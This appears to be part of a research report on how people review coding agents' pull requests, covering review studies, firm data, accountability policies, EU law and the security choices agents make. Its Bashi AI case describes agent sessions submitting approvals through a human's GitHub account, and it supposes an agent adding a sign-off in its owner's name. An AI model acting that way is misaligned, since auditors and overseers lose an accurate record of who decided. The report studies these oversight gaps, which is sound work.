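*Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026), a proposal for tools that show how agents reach their decisions, gives an invented example. In a web application, all database access must go through one component, the data-access layer. A developer asks an agent to "add a caching layer to speed up the product catalog". The agent adds a cache to the code that handles catalog requests and fills it by querying the database directly from that code. The program compiles, the existing tests pass and the catalog loads faster. The diff shows little more than a query and a new import (a line that makes other code available in the file).

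The direct query might cause no trouble for months. But if someone changes how the database stores prices, they will update the data-access layer and have no reason to look for a second query in the catalog code.

According to the paper, this change would look harmless in an ordinary diff, but that depends on whether the reviewer knows the rule. An engineer who knows it would probably object on seeing a database import in that file, while a newer colleague who doesn't would see a sensible query.

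The diff also leaves out the agent's reason. In the example, the agent's intermediate text includes a plan to query the database from the catalog code "for lower latency". Even the newer colleague would have known from reading that sentence that there had been a choice. The paper proposes that tools compare such plans with a machine-readable list of the project's rules and flag any conflict, but it reports no trial with real reviewers.

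Deletions can be harder to judge than additions. Old programs often contain ugly code, such as a short delay or a seemingly redundant check, that somebody added to work around a rare fault. Agents are good at tidying such code, but the diff shows only the deleted line, not the fault it prevented. If nobody wrote a test for that fault, the tests still pass, and the reviewer has to remember the original problem or search the project's history for it.

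### What the reviewer has to know already

The design decisions in the shop and the membership site differ a lot in how much outside knowledge a reviewer would need.

| What the agent did | What the diff shows | What a reviewer needs in order to object |
|---|---|---|
| Queried the database from the catalog code | An import and a query | The rule about the data-access layer |
| Wrote a new function to resize pictures | A tidy function with tests | The knowledge that the project already has one |
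| Stored profile pictures on the web server | The path of a folder | The plan to add a second server |
| Left a missing billing address blank | A default value | The bookkeeper's requirements |
| Deleted the old picture before receiving the new one | Two steps in that order | Only the thought that an upload might fail |

A reviewer can catch some poor design decisions by reading the change carefully. They could find the last problem from the diff alone. To find the problem with the resizing function, they would need to know about the rest of the code, which they can learn by searching it. They couldn't learn about the plan for a second server or the bookkeeper's requirements by reading the code, unless someone had written them down in the project.

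*Who Pays the Review Cost?* points out that a correct change can still be hard to review if it comes without a rationale, evidence of testing or someone accountable for it. The study surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, who mostly didn't treat AI authorship alone as a reason to reject a change. They were more willing to spend time on an agent's pull request if it was limited in scope, included reasons specific to the project, and came from someone who responded to questions.

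Those are stated preferences, and people may behave differently when they have many changes waiting for review. Still, the demand for project-specific reasons fits the problem well. An agent can easily write a polished description of caching's benefits that would apply to almost any website, but the reviewer of the catalog change needed to know why the query wasn't in the data-access layer.

### What do reviewers comment on?

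*Reviewing Beyond the Change* measured how often reviewers bring in knowledge of the surrounding code. Of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 projects, 6.5% named existing code that the pull request hadn't touched. In one case, an agent edited swapParent.ts, and the reviewer's whole comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." That function was in another file, so a reviewer couldn't have learned of it from the diff alone.

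The 6.5% suggests that reviewers comment mostly on the code shown on the screen, but it doesn't measure how many comments concern design. Reviewers can mention other code for many reasons, and one who objects to storing pictures on the server may not name any code at all.

Haider and Zimmermann sorted 19,450 comments on specific lines, from 3,177 pull requests by agents, into 12 themes. According to the summary of their results in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, reviewers often raised documentation, refactoring, code style, testing and security, as well as whether the code worked. The summary doesn't give the share of comments that were about design. The closest theme it lists is refactoring, but that includes small cleanups as well as moving code between components.

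*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined 6,819 accepted pull requests by agents. Only 1,501 (22%) had any review comments, 9,403 in total. The researchers removed automated comments, non-English comments, and remarks with no request, such as "LGTM", which left 2,735. They sorted these into categories from earlier research on code review. One category, organization of code, includes suggestions to simplify a class hierarchy or to fold a small function into the code that uses it. An objection to the choice of PDF library wouldn't obviously belong there.

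None of these counts separates out comments about choosing among workable alternatives, so the share of comments about design decisions is unknown. The closest figure comes from Bacchelli and Bird's sample at Microsoft, where about one comment in a hundred was about a high-level defect. That sample is more than a decade old, and people wrote all the code in it.

### Why do projects reject agents' pull requests?

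Reviewers who dislike a design can also reject the whole change. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests by agents, all from projects with at least 500 stars, to find out why each was rejected.

| Reason for rejection | Share | Typical signs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's work failed | 35.7% | Failed tests or checks, or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work |
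| Workflow | 31.2% | A duplicate, a newer version by someone else, or inactivity |
| No visible reason | 33.1% | Closed without a comment |

None of the study's three groups of rejections is for poor design. A maintainer who finds a working change badly designed might close it without commenting, which would put it in the last group. If the maintainer wrote a better version instead, the study would count the agent's pull request as superseded, which is a workflow reason. Poor design could therefore explain many of the rejections outside the first group, or very few.

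The researchers also read 364 merged pull requests and found no sign of feedback or correction in 79.1% of them. In 7.7%, the agent revised its work after a reviewer's feedback, and in another 7.7%, a reviewer added corrections directly. The remaining 5.5% were unclear. When reviewers did step in, they commonly addressed missing tests, the setup of automated checks or the project's conventions, and less often what the code did.

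The 79.1% is weak evidence of careless review because the share varies so much between agents. Reviewers shaped 29 of the 49 merged pull requests by GitHub's Copilot, but only one of the 167 by OpenAI's Codex. Peralta and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the projects' own review practices. Codex users may also have corrected the agent's work before opening the pull request, and those corrections would not appear in the discussion.

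### Experiments with known faults

Comments and rejections show only the problems that reviewers found. To measure how many they miss, researchers would have to plant design faults in agent-written changes, give the same changes to many reviewers and count the objections. Controlled experiments like this are rare, and there is no reliable detection rate for design faults in agents' code.

The closest tests lack either human reviewers or a design decision to review. Mitsui used a model as the reviewer. Anthropic tested people, but with a dangerous command in a permission prompt rather than a questionable design choice in a diff. Qi and colleagues came closer to real review by running performance fixes that had been merged. Almost half of the fixes changed the program's behaviour in ways the description didn't mention, but some reviewers may have noticed and accepted the changes.

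Reviewers also miss design faults in code written by people. Django's developers were experts on their project and the diff was very small, but they still accepted the fix for duplicate search results, which they later removed.

A good experiment would therefore include the same faults in changes written by people. It would also need reviewers who know the project, because a stranger would miss the rule about the data-access layer however carefully they read. This makes such experiments expensive, because researchers couldn't just hire a thousand testers and give them all the same task.

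Reviewers may find fewer poor design decisions in agents' code partly because it looks good. Pete Hodgson, head of technology at the consultancy Tribe AI, told LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, that bugs are harder to find in AI output "because everything looks so thorough and professional". The same article describes AI-generated code as solid in its details but mediocre in design. When a person writes code, careless formatting or a vague name may alert the reviewer to careless thinking, but agents' code rarely has these signs.

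The article supports this with a count by CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review. In 470 open-source pull requests, it found an average of 10.83 issues per AI-generated pull request and 6.45 per human-written one. The company benefits if people worry about AI-written code, and the count doesn't show how many of the issues a human reviewer would have missed.

### Reviewers in companies are sending more work back

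*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides the best evidence on how review changes inside companies when they adopt coding agents. The two Harvard economists used records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. Companies adopted agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare how review changed at companies that had just adopted them with how it changed at companies that hadn't yet.

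The August version of Chen and Stratton's paper covers 718 companies up to March 2026. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary, gives that version's detailed figures on code review. Chen and Stratton updated the paper in November with data up to August 2026, and Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) reports the new results.

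| Change after adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 718 | 655 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline |
| Time in review | +49% | +56.1%, from submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

A task counts as finished here when someone marks it as resolved in the company's task-tracking system, which happens once the code is in use. In the August version, the data rule out a rise of more than 12% in finished tasks. Chen and Stratton also checked whether the tasks had become bigger, which would hide a real gain, and found no sign that they had.

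Before adoption, reviewers requested changes to 13% of pull requests. Afterwards the share was 12 percentage points higher, although the pull requests hadn't become significantly larger. This counts against the idea that companies have drifted into approving changes with little review, because a reviewer who requests changes has usually read enough to find a fault. The AIDev reviewers, by contrast, requested fewer changes as they gained experience.

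Woodruff, a software engineer, wrote that most teams under pressure turn review into a rubber stamp, a day before he read the November version. He withdrew that claim, but he still suspects that companies that pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most, which is a fair reservation about the whole study.

Stricter rules could explain part of the rise. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that AI-generated code had caused outages at the engineer's company, which then began requiring a senior engineer to approve such code. Reviewers may have started sending back work they would once have approved.

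AI reviewers could explain much of the rise in comments, but not all of the rise in change requests. According to Pipeline Mag, AI tools wrote 23.3% of review comments. If the 35% rise includes those, comments by people rose by only about 4% (1.35 × 0.767 ≈ 1.04). The tools were active on 10.8% of pull requests, so even if they had requested changes on every one of those, they couldn't account for the full 12-point rise in change requests.

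The figures also don't show what reviewers objected to. Reviewers may have been catching queries in the wrong layer, or asking for missing tests and clearer names. About three-quarters of pull requests still went through without a request for changes. The number of reported bugs per developer didn't change significantly in the November version, but a cache in the wrong place wouldn't lead to a bug report until someone ran into a problem it caused.

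Woodruff attributes the gap between the extra code and the finished work to faults that reviewers caught. That probably explains some of it, but companies may also have used agents to write code that no task required, such as internal tools and experiments. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, found a similar drop-off. Three generations of AI tools together raised the number of commits by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Many projects on GitHub have a single developer and no reviewer, so review is unlikely to be the only cause.

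### Who has time to read it all?

Someone familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews in Chen and Stratton's November data. That helps with design, because these reviewers are the most likely to know about the data-access layer. Relying on them also limits how fast a company can expand review, since new employees need time to learn the system. Pipeline Mag describes one project in the study where a single senior engineer did all the approvals and got to a junior colleague's code about once a week.

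A calculation with assumed numbers illustrates the load on someone in that position. Suppose ten changes of 300 lines each arrive in a day, and the reviewer reads 400 lines an hour:

10 × 300 ÷ 400 = 7.5 hours

That is a full working day. If a quarter of the changes need a second full reading, the total rises to about 9.4 hours. A reviewer who reads twice as fast would still spend almost five hours on the diffs alone. For comparison, the median reviewer in the Google study had four changes a week, and the median change was 24 lines long. At 400 lines an hour, four changes of that size take about 15 minutes.

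Most developers face far fewer than ten such changes a day. Pipeline Mag cites an estimate that agents added roughly 1,500 lines per worker per month at the companies in the August version. Reading those lines would take each worker under four hours a month if everyone shared the work equally. The load becomes a problem when the extra code goes to the few people who know a system well, or when one colleague runs many agents at once.

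Companies have a strong incentive to shorten the wait for approval. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 if review keeps its current pace, and 341.4% if it speeds up as much as coding does. Any forecast that far ahead depends heavily on its assumptions. Woodruff worries about how managers will use the forecast, because the time to approval falls just as much when reviewers stop reading as when changes become easier to understand.

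### How well do reviewers think they understand the code?

In a survey sponsored by CodeRabbit, LeadDev also polled 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...*, reports that 82% said developers at their organisation still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

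More than half (58%) said they understood the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Understanding the intent is enough to judge some design decisions. A reviewer who knows that a change is meant to make the catalog faster can judge whether a cache is the right solution, but may overlook where the cache gets its data.

Only 18% of LeadDev's respondents said that reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the architecture and how much of the system it could break. This was the survey's closest question to whether reviewers can find a poor design decision, and most respondents evidently doubted it. The answers don't show that agents caused the problem, though. Reviewers at Microsoft struggled to understand their colleagues' changes in 2013, and LeadDev didn't ask how often reviewers had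 enough context before teams used agents.

The survey also conflicts with Chen and Stratton on the size of pull requests. Two-thirds of respondents said that pull requests had grown, but the company records, which run to March 2026, show no significant change. Agents may have begun to submit larger changes since then, or respondents may have remembered the biggest ones. The survey's sponsor sells automated review, so it gains from answers that make human review look overwhelmed, and 377 people can't represent the whole profession.

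Reviewers who can't read everything closely could still protect the design by concentrating on the changes that matter most. But 68% of the respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes those are.

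## What does an approval show about who decided?

An approval on GitHub records an account name, a version of the code, a verdict and a time. Companies show these records to auditors as evidence that somebody other than the author examined each change. The evidence is only good if each account is used only by one person, but coding agents can act through the accounts of the people who run them.

### Separation of duties

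The rule that auditors call separation of duties requires someone other than the person who wrote a change to approve it. Accountants apply the same rule to payments, so the clerk who enters an invoice can't also release the money. In software, a programmer's mistake or sabotage then reaches the product only if a second person misses it or goes along with it.

Auditors can't watch thousands of reviews, so they check records afterwards. GitHub's records suit them because the platform creates one in the same format each time someone approves a change, at the moment of approval. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), a review of proposals for changing how programmers collaborate, lists accountability as one of the five roles of a pull request, because a pull request records who proposed a change and who approved it.

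As long as people rarely shared their accounts, an auditor could reasonably assume that a second person had at least accepted the change.

### Twelve weeks at Bashi AI

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how that assumption failed at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software analyses borrowers' financial documents for credit funds. Manji is the company's technical lead, so he was studying his own firm and, to a large extent, his own conduct.

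Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, a common assessment of how a business safeguards its customers' data, because prospective clients wanted to know how it protected their confidential documents. Under SOC 2, companies are expected to authorise, test and approve changes in a controlled way. A second person doesn't have to review each change, but Bashi AI chose to use approval by someone other than the author as its evidence of that control.

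The engineering team was Manji and two software engineers, who reviewed pull requests and wrote code with agents. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. One session organised the work and merged finished changes, others each built a feature, and another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. All the sessions used Manji's GitHub account, because no agent had its own account.

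The team merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji associates 657 of them (84%) with agents. Of those, 229 carried an explicit marker, and the other 428 came from his account, which his agent sessions used for nearly everything. He could check 342 of the 428 against saved transcripts, and found that an agent session had opened 330 of the 342.

From 28 September, a stricter rule required the team to get a passing test run and an approval from an account other than the author's before merging a change into the main code. All 263 merges into the main code between 3 October and the end of the study, excluding automated dependency updates, met this rule. Some other merges during the twelve weeks lacked the required evidence.

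| Account that approved | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | Manji's, used by agents | 185 |
| An engineer's | An engineer's | 7 |
| Only Manji's, with an agent submitting the approval | An engineer's | 71 |

In 57 of the 71 cases in the last row, the engineer's change also had a marker showing that an agent had worked on it. In those cases, one agent built the change and another submitted the approval, but GitHub's records showed two people.

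From 28 September onwards, Manji's account approved 86 of his colleagues' pull requests, including those 71. An agent session submitted every approval, usually using a script that approved only if all the automated checks had passed.

The team had intended to work this way. Sometimes Manji made the decision and a session passed it on, and sometimes he left the decision to a session he had told to look for faults. He didn't record which was which, so nobody can now establish whether a person made the decision behind each of the 71 approvals, which account for more than a quarter of the merges.

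### Account, actor and decision-maker

An approval involves an account, an actor and a decision-maker. The account is the identity that GitHub displays. The actor submits the approval, and could be the account's owner or an agent using the owner's login. The decision-maker judges that the change should be merged. When a programmer reads a colleague's change and clicks "approve", the programmer is the account's owner, the actor and the decision-maker.

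At Bashi AI, a session acted through Manji's account, but either Manji or the session could have made the decision. The next table shows how one of the engineers' changes moved through the process, based on Manji's comparison of GitHub's records with the transcripts.

| Step | What the evidence establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the change | That an agent took part, if it left a marker | How much the agent wrote |
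| Reviewing the code | What the session's own review found | What any person read |
| Deciding to accept it | Nothing | Whether Manji or the session decided |
| Submitting the approval | The account and the session | Nothing important |
| Merging | The account, and usually the session or script | Who gave the instruction |

Without the transcripts, we also wouldn't know who acted. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so a company that investigated an approval three months later might find only the account name. Manji also had no transcripts from the engineers' computers and couldn't check whether agents had submitted the engineers' approvals too.

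An approval record can be misleading even when it's clear who decided. One engineer approved two agent-built changes on the condition that somebody fix a figure that would otherwise be taken as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through Manji's account without the fix. A count of approvals would therefore include two changes that the engineer had decided weren't ready.

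By mid-October, 43 of the 71 merges had reached the live product, where an auditor would probably examine them. Manji expects an auditor to assume that he gave the approvals himself, so he plans to disclose how they came about and to give agents separate identities. No auditor had assessed the evidence when he wrote the paper.

Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with help from Claude. Outsiders can't inspect the company's private records. But the findings are not favorable to him, and few outsiders could have matched approvals to transcripts. Evidence from one three-person team can show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

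### When review mattered to the engineers

Manji also asked the two engineers whether they had read and understood every changed line when reviewing agents' work. One rated their agreement 3 out of 5 and the other 4.

The first engineer used review agents that read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then checked the findings, read the text that would go out under their name and decided whether to block the change. Agents contributed to the engineers' approvals too, but here a person reports making the decision. The other engineer checked the tests that agents had written and looked for overengineering, which is closer to reviewing the design.

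Both said that review mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the diff. The first ran one agent's test five times and it failed three times, although the automated checks had passed "green by luck". The fix went in before the merge. The second gave the example of trying boundary values, the largest and smallest inputs a program should accept, and thought that reading the diff alone added little.

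These answers fit the example of the product-catalog cache, where a reviewer could object only if they knew a rule that wasn't in the diff. They also suggest that a person who checks an agent's review instead of the code may miss whatever the agent missed. The engineers may have been polite about the process, because Manji is their manager and, with only two of them, they could hardly be anonymous.

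### Who merges agents' work in public projects?

Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, point out that GitHub's logs record who merged a pull request but not who decided to merge it. They classified 29,585 pull requests from the AIDev dataset, mostly from mid-2025, by who made the first commit and who merged it. They call the account that merged a pull request its approver, even if that account never submitted a formal approval.

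Agents' accounts opened at least 96% of the pull requests made with Cursor, Devin and GitHub's Copilot, while people's accounts opened more than 95% of those made with OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools. People's accounts did nearly all the merging for all five tools. Automated accounts merged only 54 pull requests in total, or 0.24% of those merged.

In 33 of the 54, a person had completed a review before the automated account merged the change, so the account was probably carrying out that person's decision. The other 21 had no recorded review, but someone may have set those projects to merge changes automatically once the tests passed. Chung and Hassan therefore treat 21 of the 29,585 (0.07%) as an upper bound on merges that agents made on their own authority.

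The Bashi AI case suggests that this bound could be too low. Chung and Hassan counted an account as an agent if GitHub labelled it a bot or its name contained a word such as "copilot" or "devin", and counted every other account as human. This method would count Manji's sessions as human, along with any other agent that uses its owner's login. Accounts belonging to people did almost all the merging. In mid-2025, people probably made most of those merge decisions, but the logs are not enough to confirm it.

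Even when a person merges the work, that person is often the one who submitted it. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the same account submitted and merged the work in 77.5% of merged pull requests by agents, compared with 57.6% of those by people. Someone else may still have approved these changes before the merge, and many public projects never promised separation of duties. A company that did promise it would need to show that another person had approved such changes.

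### Who answers for a poor decision?

Someone can be held responsible for code even if nobody knows who made the design decisions. Chung and Hassan distinguish endorsement, which means clearly accepting a particular change, from accountability, which means being responsible for the code once it is in the project. A team can be accountable for code that no person clearly endorsed.

Some large open-source projects make the person who submits the code responsible for it. LLVM, a collection of tools that many programming languages use to turn source code into programs, lets contributors use any AI tool, but under its *AI Tool Use Policy*, the contributor "is always the author and is fully accountable". Contributors must read everything the tool generated before asking anyone to review it, and should be able to answer questions about it. The policy also covers design proposals, and it bans agents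 that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, except for one maintenance bot.

LLVM introduced the policy because low-value contributions made with AI had increased during 2025 and were taking up reviewers' time, according to the commit that added it, *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. The project now wants a human author to vouch for the value of each contribution.

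Contributions to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have long carried a Signed-off-by line, in which the submitter certifies the right to contribute the code. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add this line because only people can legally make the certification. The person who submits the code must review all of it and take full responsibility for it. The Linux 7.0 version of the rules also asked contributors to name the agent and model in an Assisted-by line, so the kernel's history can show both the tool used and the person responsible for the code.

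Neither rule can prove that the person read the code. A sign-off is just a line of text, so an agent that ignored the rule could add one in its owner's name. LLVM expects contributors to answer questions, which gives reviewers a better test. Someone who can explain why a query bypasses the data-access layer has probably thought about that decision, even if the agent made it first.

Most projects have no such policy. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of GitHub's 1,000 most-starred projects. Of those policies, 74% required human involvement, so fewer than one in ten of the 1,000 projects had a written rule requiring it.

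### What EU law puts on the manufacturer

For commercial software in the European Union, two laws place duties on the manufacturer, whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

| Law | What the manufacturer must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | Since 11 September 2026 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Compensate people harmed by a defective product, including software | To products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026 |
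| Cyber Resilience Act, design and maintenance duties | Build and maintain products to set security requirements | From 11 December 2027 |

#### Compensation for defective software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, has one designed or made, or sells one under their own name. So a company whose agents write its app is still the manufacturer.

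The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Some guides still give the original date of 9 December, which the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed. Member states carry out the directive through their own laws, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that Germany's takes effect on 9 December. Older products stay under the previous rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026). An agent's rewrite of an old program could be such a modification.

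An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. A company therefore can't avoid liability just by showing that a reviewer approved the change. It can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but that would rarely excuse an ordinary poor choice in the code.

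The directive covers only death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used professionally. Suppose a commercial photo app deletes the old picture before receiving the new one, as the membership site did, and a failed upload destroys somebody's family photos. The owner could claim compensation for a resulting financial loss if a court found the app defective. But the shop's bookkeeper couldn't claim for hours spent correcting invoices with blank addresses, and the company itself bears the cost of many poor design decisions.

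Records of how the software was developed could still matter in court. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include review comments and agents' transcripts. If the company doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

The company can't reduce what it owes the injured person by showing that someone else contributed to the harm. It may be able to recover money afterwards from another liable business, such as the maker of a faulty component. Under the directive's definitions, it is unclear whether code written by an agent counts as a component made by the agent's developer.

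#### Security duties

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software supplied commercially. It usually doesn't cover ordinary websites. But if the owner of the membership site sold a phone app that needed the site's server to load profile pictures, the act would cover both the app and the part of the server that supports it.

Manufacturers must already report any vulnerability they know attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. This duty includes products on the market before the rest of the act applies. From December 2027, manufacturers must also assess security risks, account for them in planning and design, and document the assessment. They must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Fines under the act can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide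 annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The act exempts people who contribute code to open-source projects they aren't responsible for. So an LLVM contributor who uses an agent is accountable to the project for the agent's work, but a company that builds LLVM into a commercial product has a manufacturer's duties under the act.

The act also requires the manufacturer to exercise due diligence over third-party components, including free open-source packages, whether an engineer or an agent picked them. If an agent adds a PDF library and the engineer accepts the permission prompt without looking into the library, the manufacturer still has to check that it doesn't make the product less secure.

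## What happens to security when the agent makes the choices?

A developer who asks for a login page without mentioning security leaves the agent to decide how to store passwords, how many wrong guesses to allow and what error messages reveal. The page will work with almost any of these choices, so someone trying it out is unlikely to notice an insecure one.

Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, tested what agents do when requests describe features in detail but leave most of the security choices open. They had Claude Code (running Opus 4.6) and Codex (running GPT-5.4) build the same web application through six requests in a row, covering logins, file uploads, search, administrator pages, messages from an outside service and settings for live use. Each agent built the application three times in each of two frameworks (ready-made foundations for web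 applications), for a total of 12 sessions.

Ong and Vikati then ran 33 tests against each finished application. Twenty-five checked stated requirements, such as rejecting every upload that wasn't a CSV or JSON file. The agents met 92% to 96% of these requirements with the FastAPI framework, and an average of 73% to 75% with Next.js. The other eight tests checked for protections that nobody had requested.

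| Protection that nobody requested | Applications that had it |
|---|---|
| The login page doesn't reveal which email addresses have accounts | 12 of 12 |
| An uploaded file's name can't direct it outside the upload folder | 12 of 12 |
| A negative page number in a search does no harm | 12 of 12 |
| The application rejects the password "a" | 3 of 12 |
| Repeated wrong passwords lead to a delay or a lockout | 0 of 12 |
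| Responses carry security headers, which tell browsers to apply extra protections (three tests) | 0 of 12 |

In four of its six sessions, Claude installed a well-regarded package for storing passwords safely but let users choose one-letter passwords.

Ong and Vikati point out that the missing login limit may not matter to a company whose traffic passes through a service such as Cloudflare, which can slow down attackers before they reach the application. But none of the requests mentioned such a service, and a developer who assumed that the agent had dealt with password guessing would be wrong every time.

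Static scanners, which read code and package lists to find known faults, found nothing in any of the 12 sessions. They look for dangerous lines of code, so they can't detect a missing limit on login attempts. Tests on the running applications did find problems. For example, both agents left a full description of the FastAPI service's web addresses open to the public, which would save an attacker some of the work of finding them.

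### Why did the framework matter more than the agent?

Claude averaged 96% on the stated requirements with FastAPI but 73% with Next.js, and Codex averaged 92% and 75%. With the same framework, the two agents were at most four points apart.

FastAPI has built-in components that handle some security tasks. One controls which other websites may read the application's responses, and an agent can turn it on with about four lines of code. Another rejects input in the wrong format. Next.js has no equivalent, so the agents wrote these rules by hand and often made mistakes. In two of its three Next.js sessions, Claude built an upload page that accepted an .exe file, even though the request was to reject everything except CSV and JSON.

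Ong and Vikati attribute about half of the difference between the frameworks to six tests that FastAPI makes easier to pass, and the rest to the agents writing weaker code. A team may therefore improve its security more by choosing a framework with safe defaults than by switching agents.

The experiment is small, so a few more runs could shift the averages a lot. With Next.js, Claude's three scores ranged from 60% to 92% and Codex's from 56% to 88%. All six Next.js applications also failed the study's functional check, and some security tests may have failed only because features didn't work. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. The zeros in the table are more reliable than the averages because they were the same for both agents and both frameworks.

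### Should the agent install a package or write the code?

The agents differed most clearly in where they got their security code. In every session, Claude installed packages for storing passwords and handling logins. Codex stored passwords using functions built into the programming language, and in at least two of its six sessions it wrote its own code for login tokens.

A token is a short signed text that the server gives a user's browser after login. The browser sends it back with every request, and the server checks the signature to confirm that nobody has altered it. A reviewer can check a call to a well-known token package in a minute or two. Hand-written token code takes longer, because the reviewer has to think of ways to forge a token and check whether the code prevents each one.

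One of Codex's versions compared signatures with the language's ordinary equality operator, which may finish slightly sooner when the first characters are wrong. In theory, an attacker could use those timing differences to work out a valid signature piece by piece, although this is difficult over a network. The code also didn't check the field that specifies a token's signing method. In some token code, an attacker can use that field to claim that no signature is needed. The login worked normally, and a reviewer without a background in security would have had little reason to question either detail.

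Using packages is also risky, because whoever controls a package can put code into every project that installs it. On 31 March 2026, an attacker took over the account of the lead maintainer of axios, a package with about 83 million downloads a week, and published two versions that included a program for remotely controlling victims' computers. The security company Socket flagged them within six minutes. Earlier that month, another group compromised three other widely used tools within five days. Custom code avoids this risk, but the team has to find and fix its flaws without an outside maintainer's help.

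For login tokens, a package is usually better, since many people have already checked it for the mistakes Codex made. The case for a package is weaker when the alternative is ten lines of code that format a date. Reviewers may have to make this judgement more often now, because the newer Claude models that Amplifying tested in June wrote more features themselves.

#### Asking for security adds packages

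A developer could try to fix the omissions by mentioning security in the request. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) tested this on 400 small and medium-sized web applications. Claude Code and Codex each built 100 applications from a plain description, then built them again with one paragraph of security requirements added to the description, including safe password storage, checks on user input and secure login sessions.

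| | Plain request | With the security paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner findings per application | 20.1 | 13.5 |
| Serious findings in the applications' own code, total | 103 | 54 |
| Packages declared per application | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| Serious warnings about packages, total | 198 | 344 |

The paragraph reduced findings by about a third with both agents, a good result for text that a team can write once and reuse. But it also doubled the number of packages, some of which were unnecessary. Among 38 pairs of JavaScript applications whose descriptions mentioned no users or accounts, 36 of those built with the paragraph included a login or session package, compared with 17 of those built without it.

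Three packages accounted for all the serious warnings that appeared only with the security paragraph. One was bcrypt, the usual package for storing passwords, which is installed using build tools with known flaws. Some agents instead chose bcryptjs, which does the same job without those tools, but a reviewer reading the list of packages would see only two extra letters in the name. Twelve applications used only such alternatives and had no serious warnings, while the 67 that used at least one package with flawed build tools averaged 5.1.

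Andročec didn't confirm that anyone could exploit the flaws the scanner reported. The extra warnings came from having more packages, since the number of warnings per package didn't rise. The agents chose between bcrypt and bcryptjs themselves, so the 12 applications may have differed in other ways.

Andročec's scanners found an average of 17 problems per application, while Ong and Vikati's static scanners found none. Much of the difference comes from what the scanners examined. About half of Andročec's findings came from a scanner that checks the running application for problems such as missing security headers. Another fifth were warnings about packages, and these depend on the packages chosen and the flaws researchers had published by the time of the scan.

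### How secure is the code on harder tasks?

Researchers have been finding insecure code from AI tools since those tools only did autocomplete. Andročec describes two of the best-known studies. Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub's Copilot 89 tasks where a security mistake was easy to make, and about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. Perry and colleagues found that people who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were also more likely to believe it was secure. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, points out that another user study, by Sandoval and colleagues, had partly conflicting results. These studies cover tools that suggested short passages of code to a programmer, so their percentages don't carry over to current agents.

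*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models as agents on 450 tasks in seven languages. The researchers made the tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities by removing the faulty code and varying amounts of the code around it. They then asked the agent to write the missing part from a description that never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

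The agents' code worked in 74% to 91% of tasks, but it both worked and resisted the attack in only 16% to 25%. Claude Fable 5 did both most often, yet it resisted the attack at all three task sizes in only about 12% of the 150 cases, so writing a secure version of a function once didn't mean it would do so again in a larger task.

In one task, the agent had to rebuild a feature that imports files in YAML, a common text format for settings. Kimi K3 read 11 related files, wrote 207 lines, tested its work and fixed a bug it found. Its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it loaded YAML files with a function that lets the sender of a file create arbitrary objects inside the program. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe version of the same function, which would differ by little more than a word in a diff.

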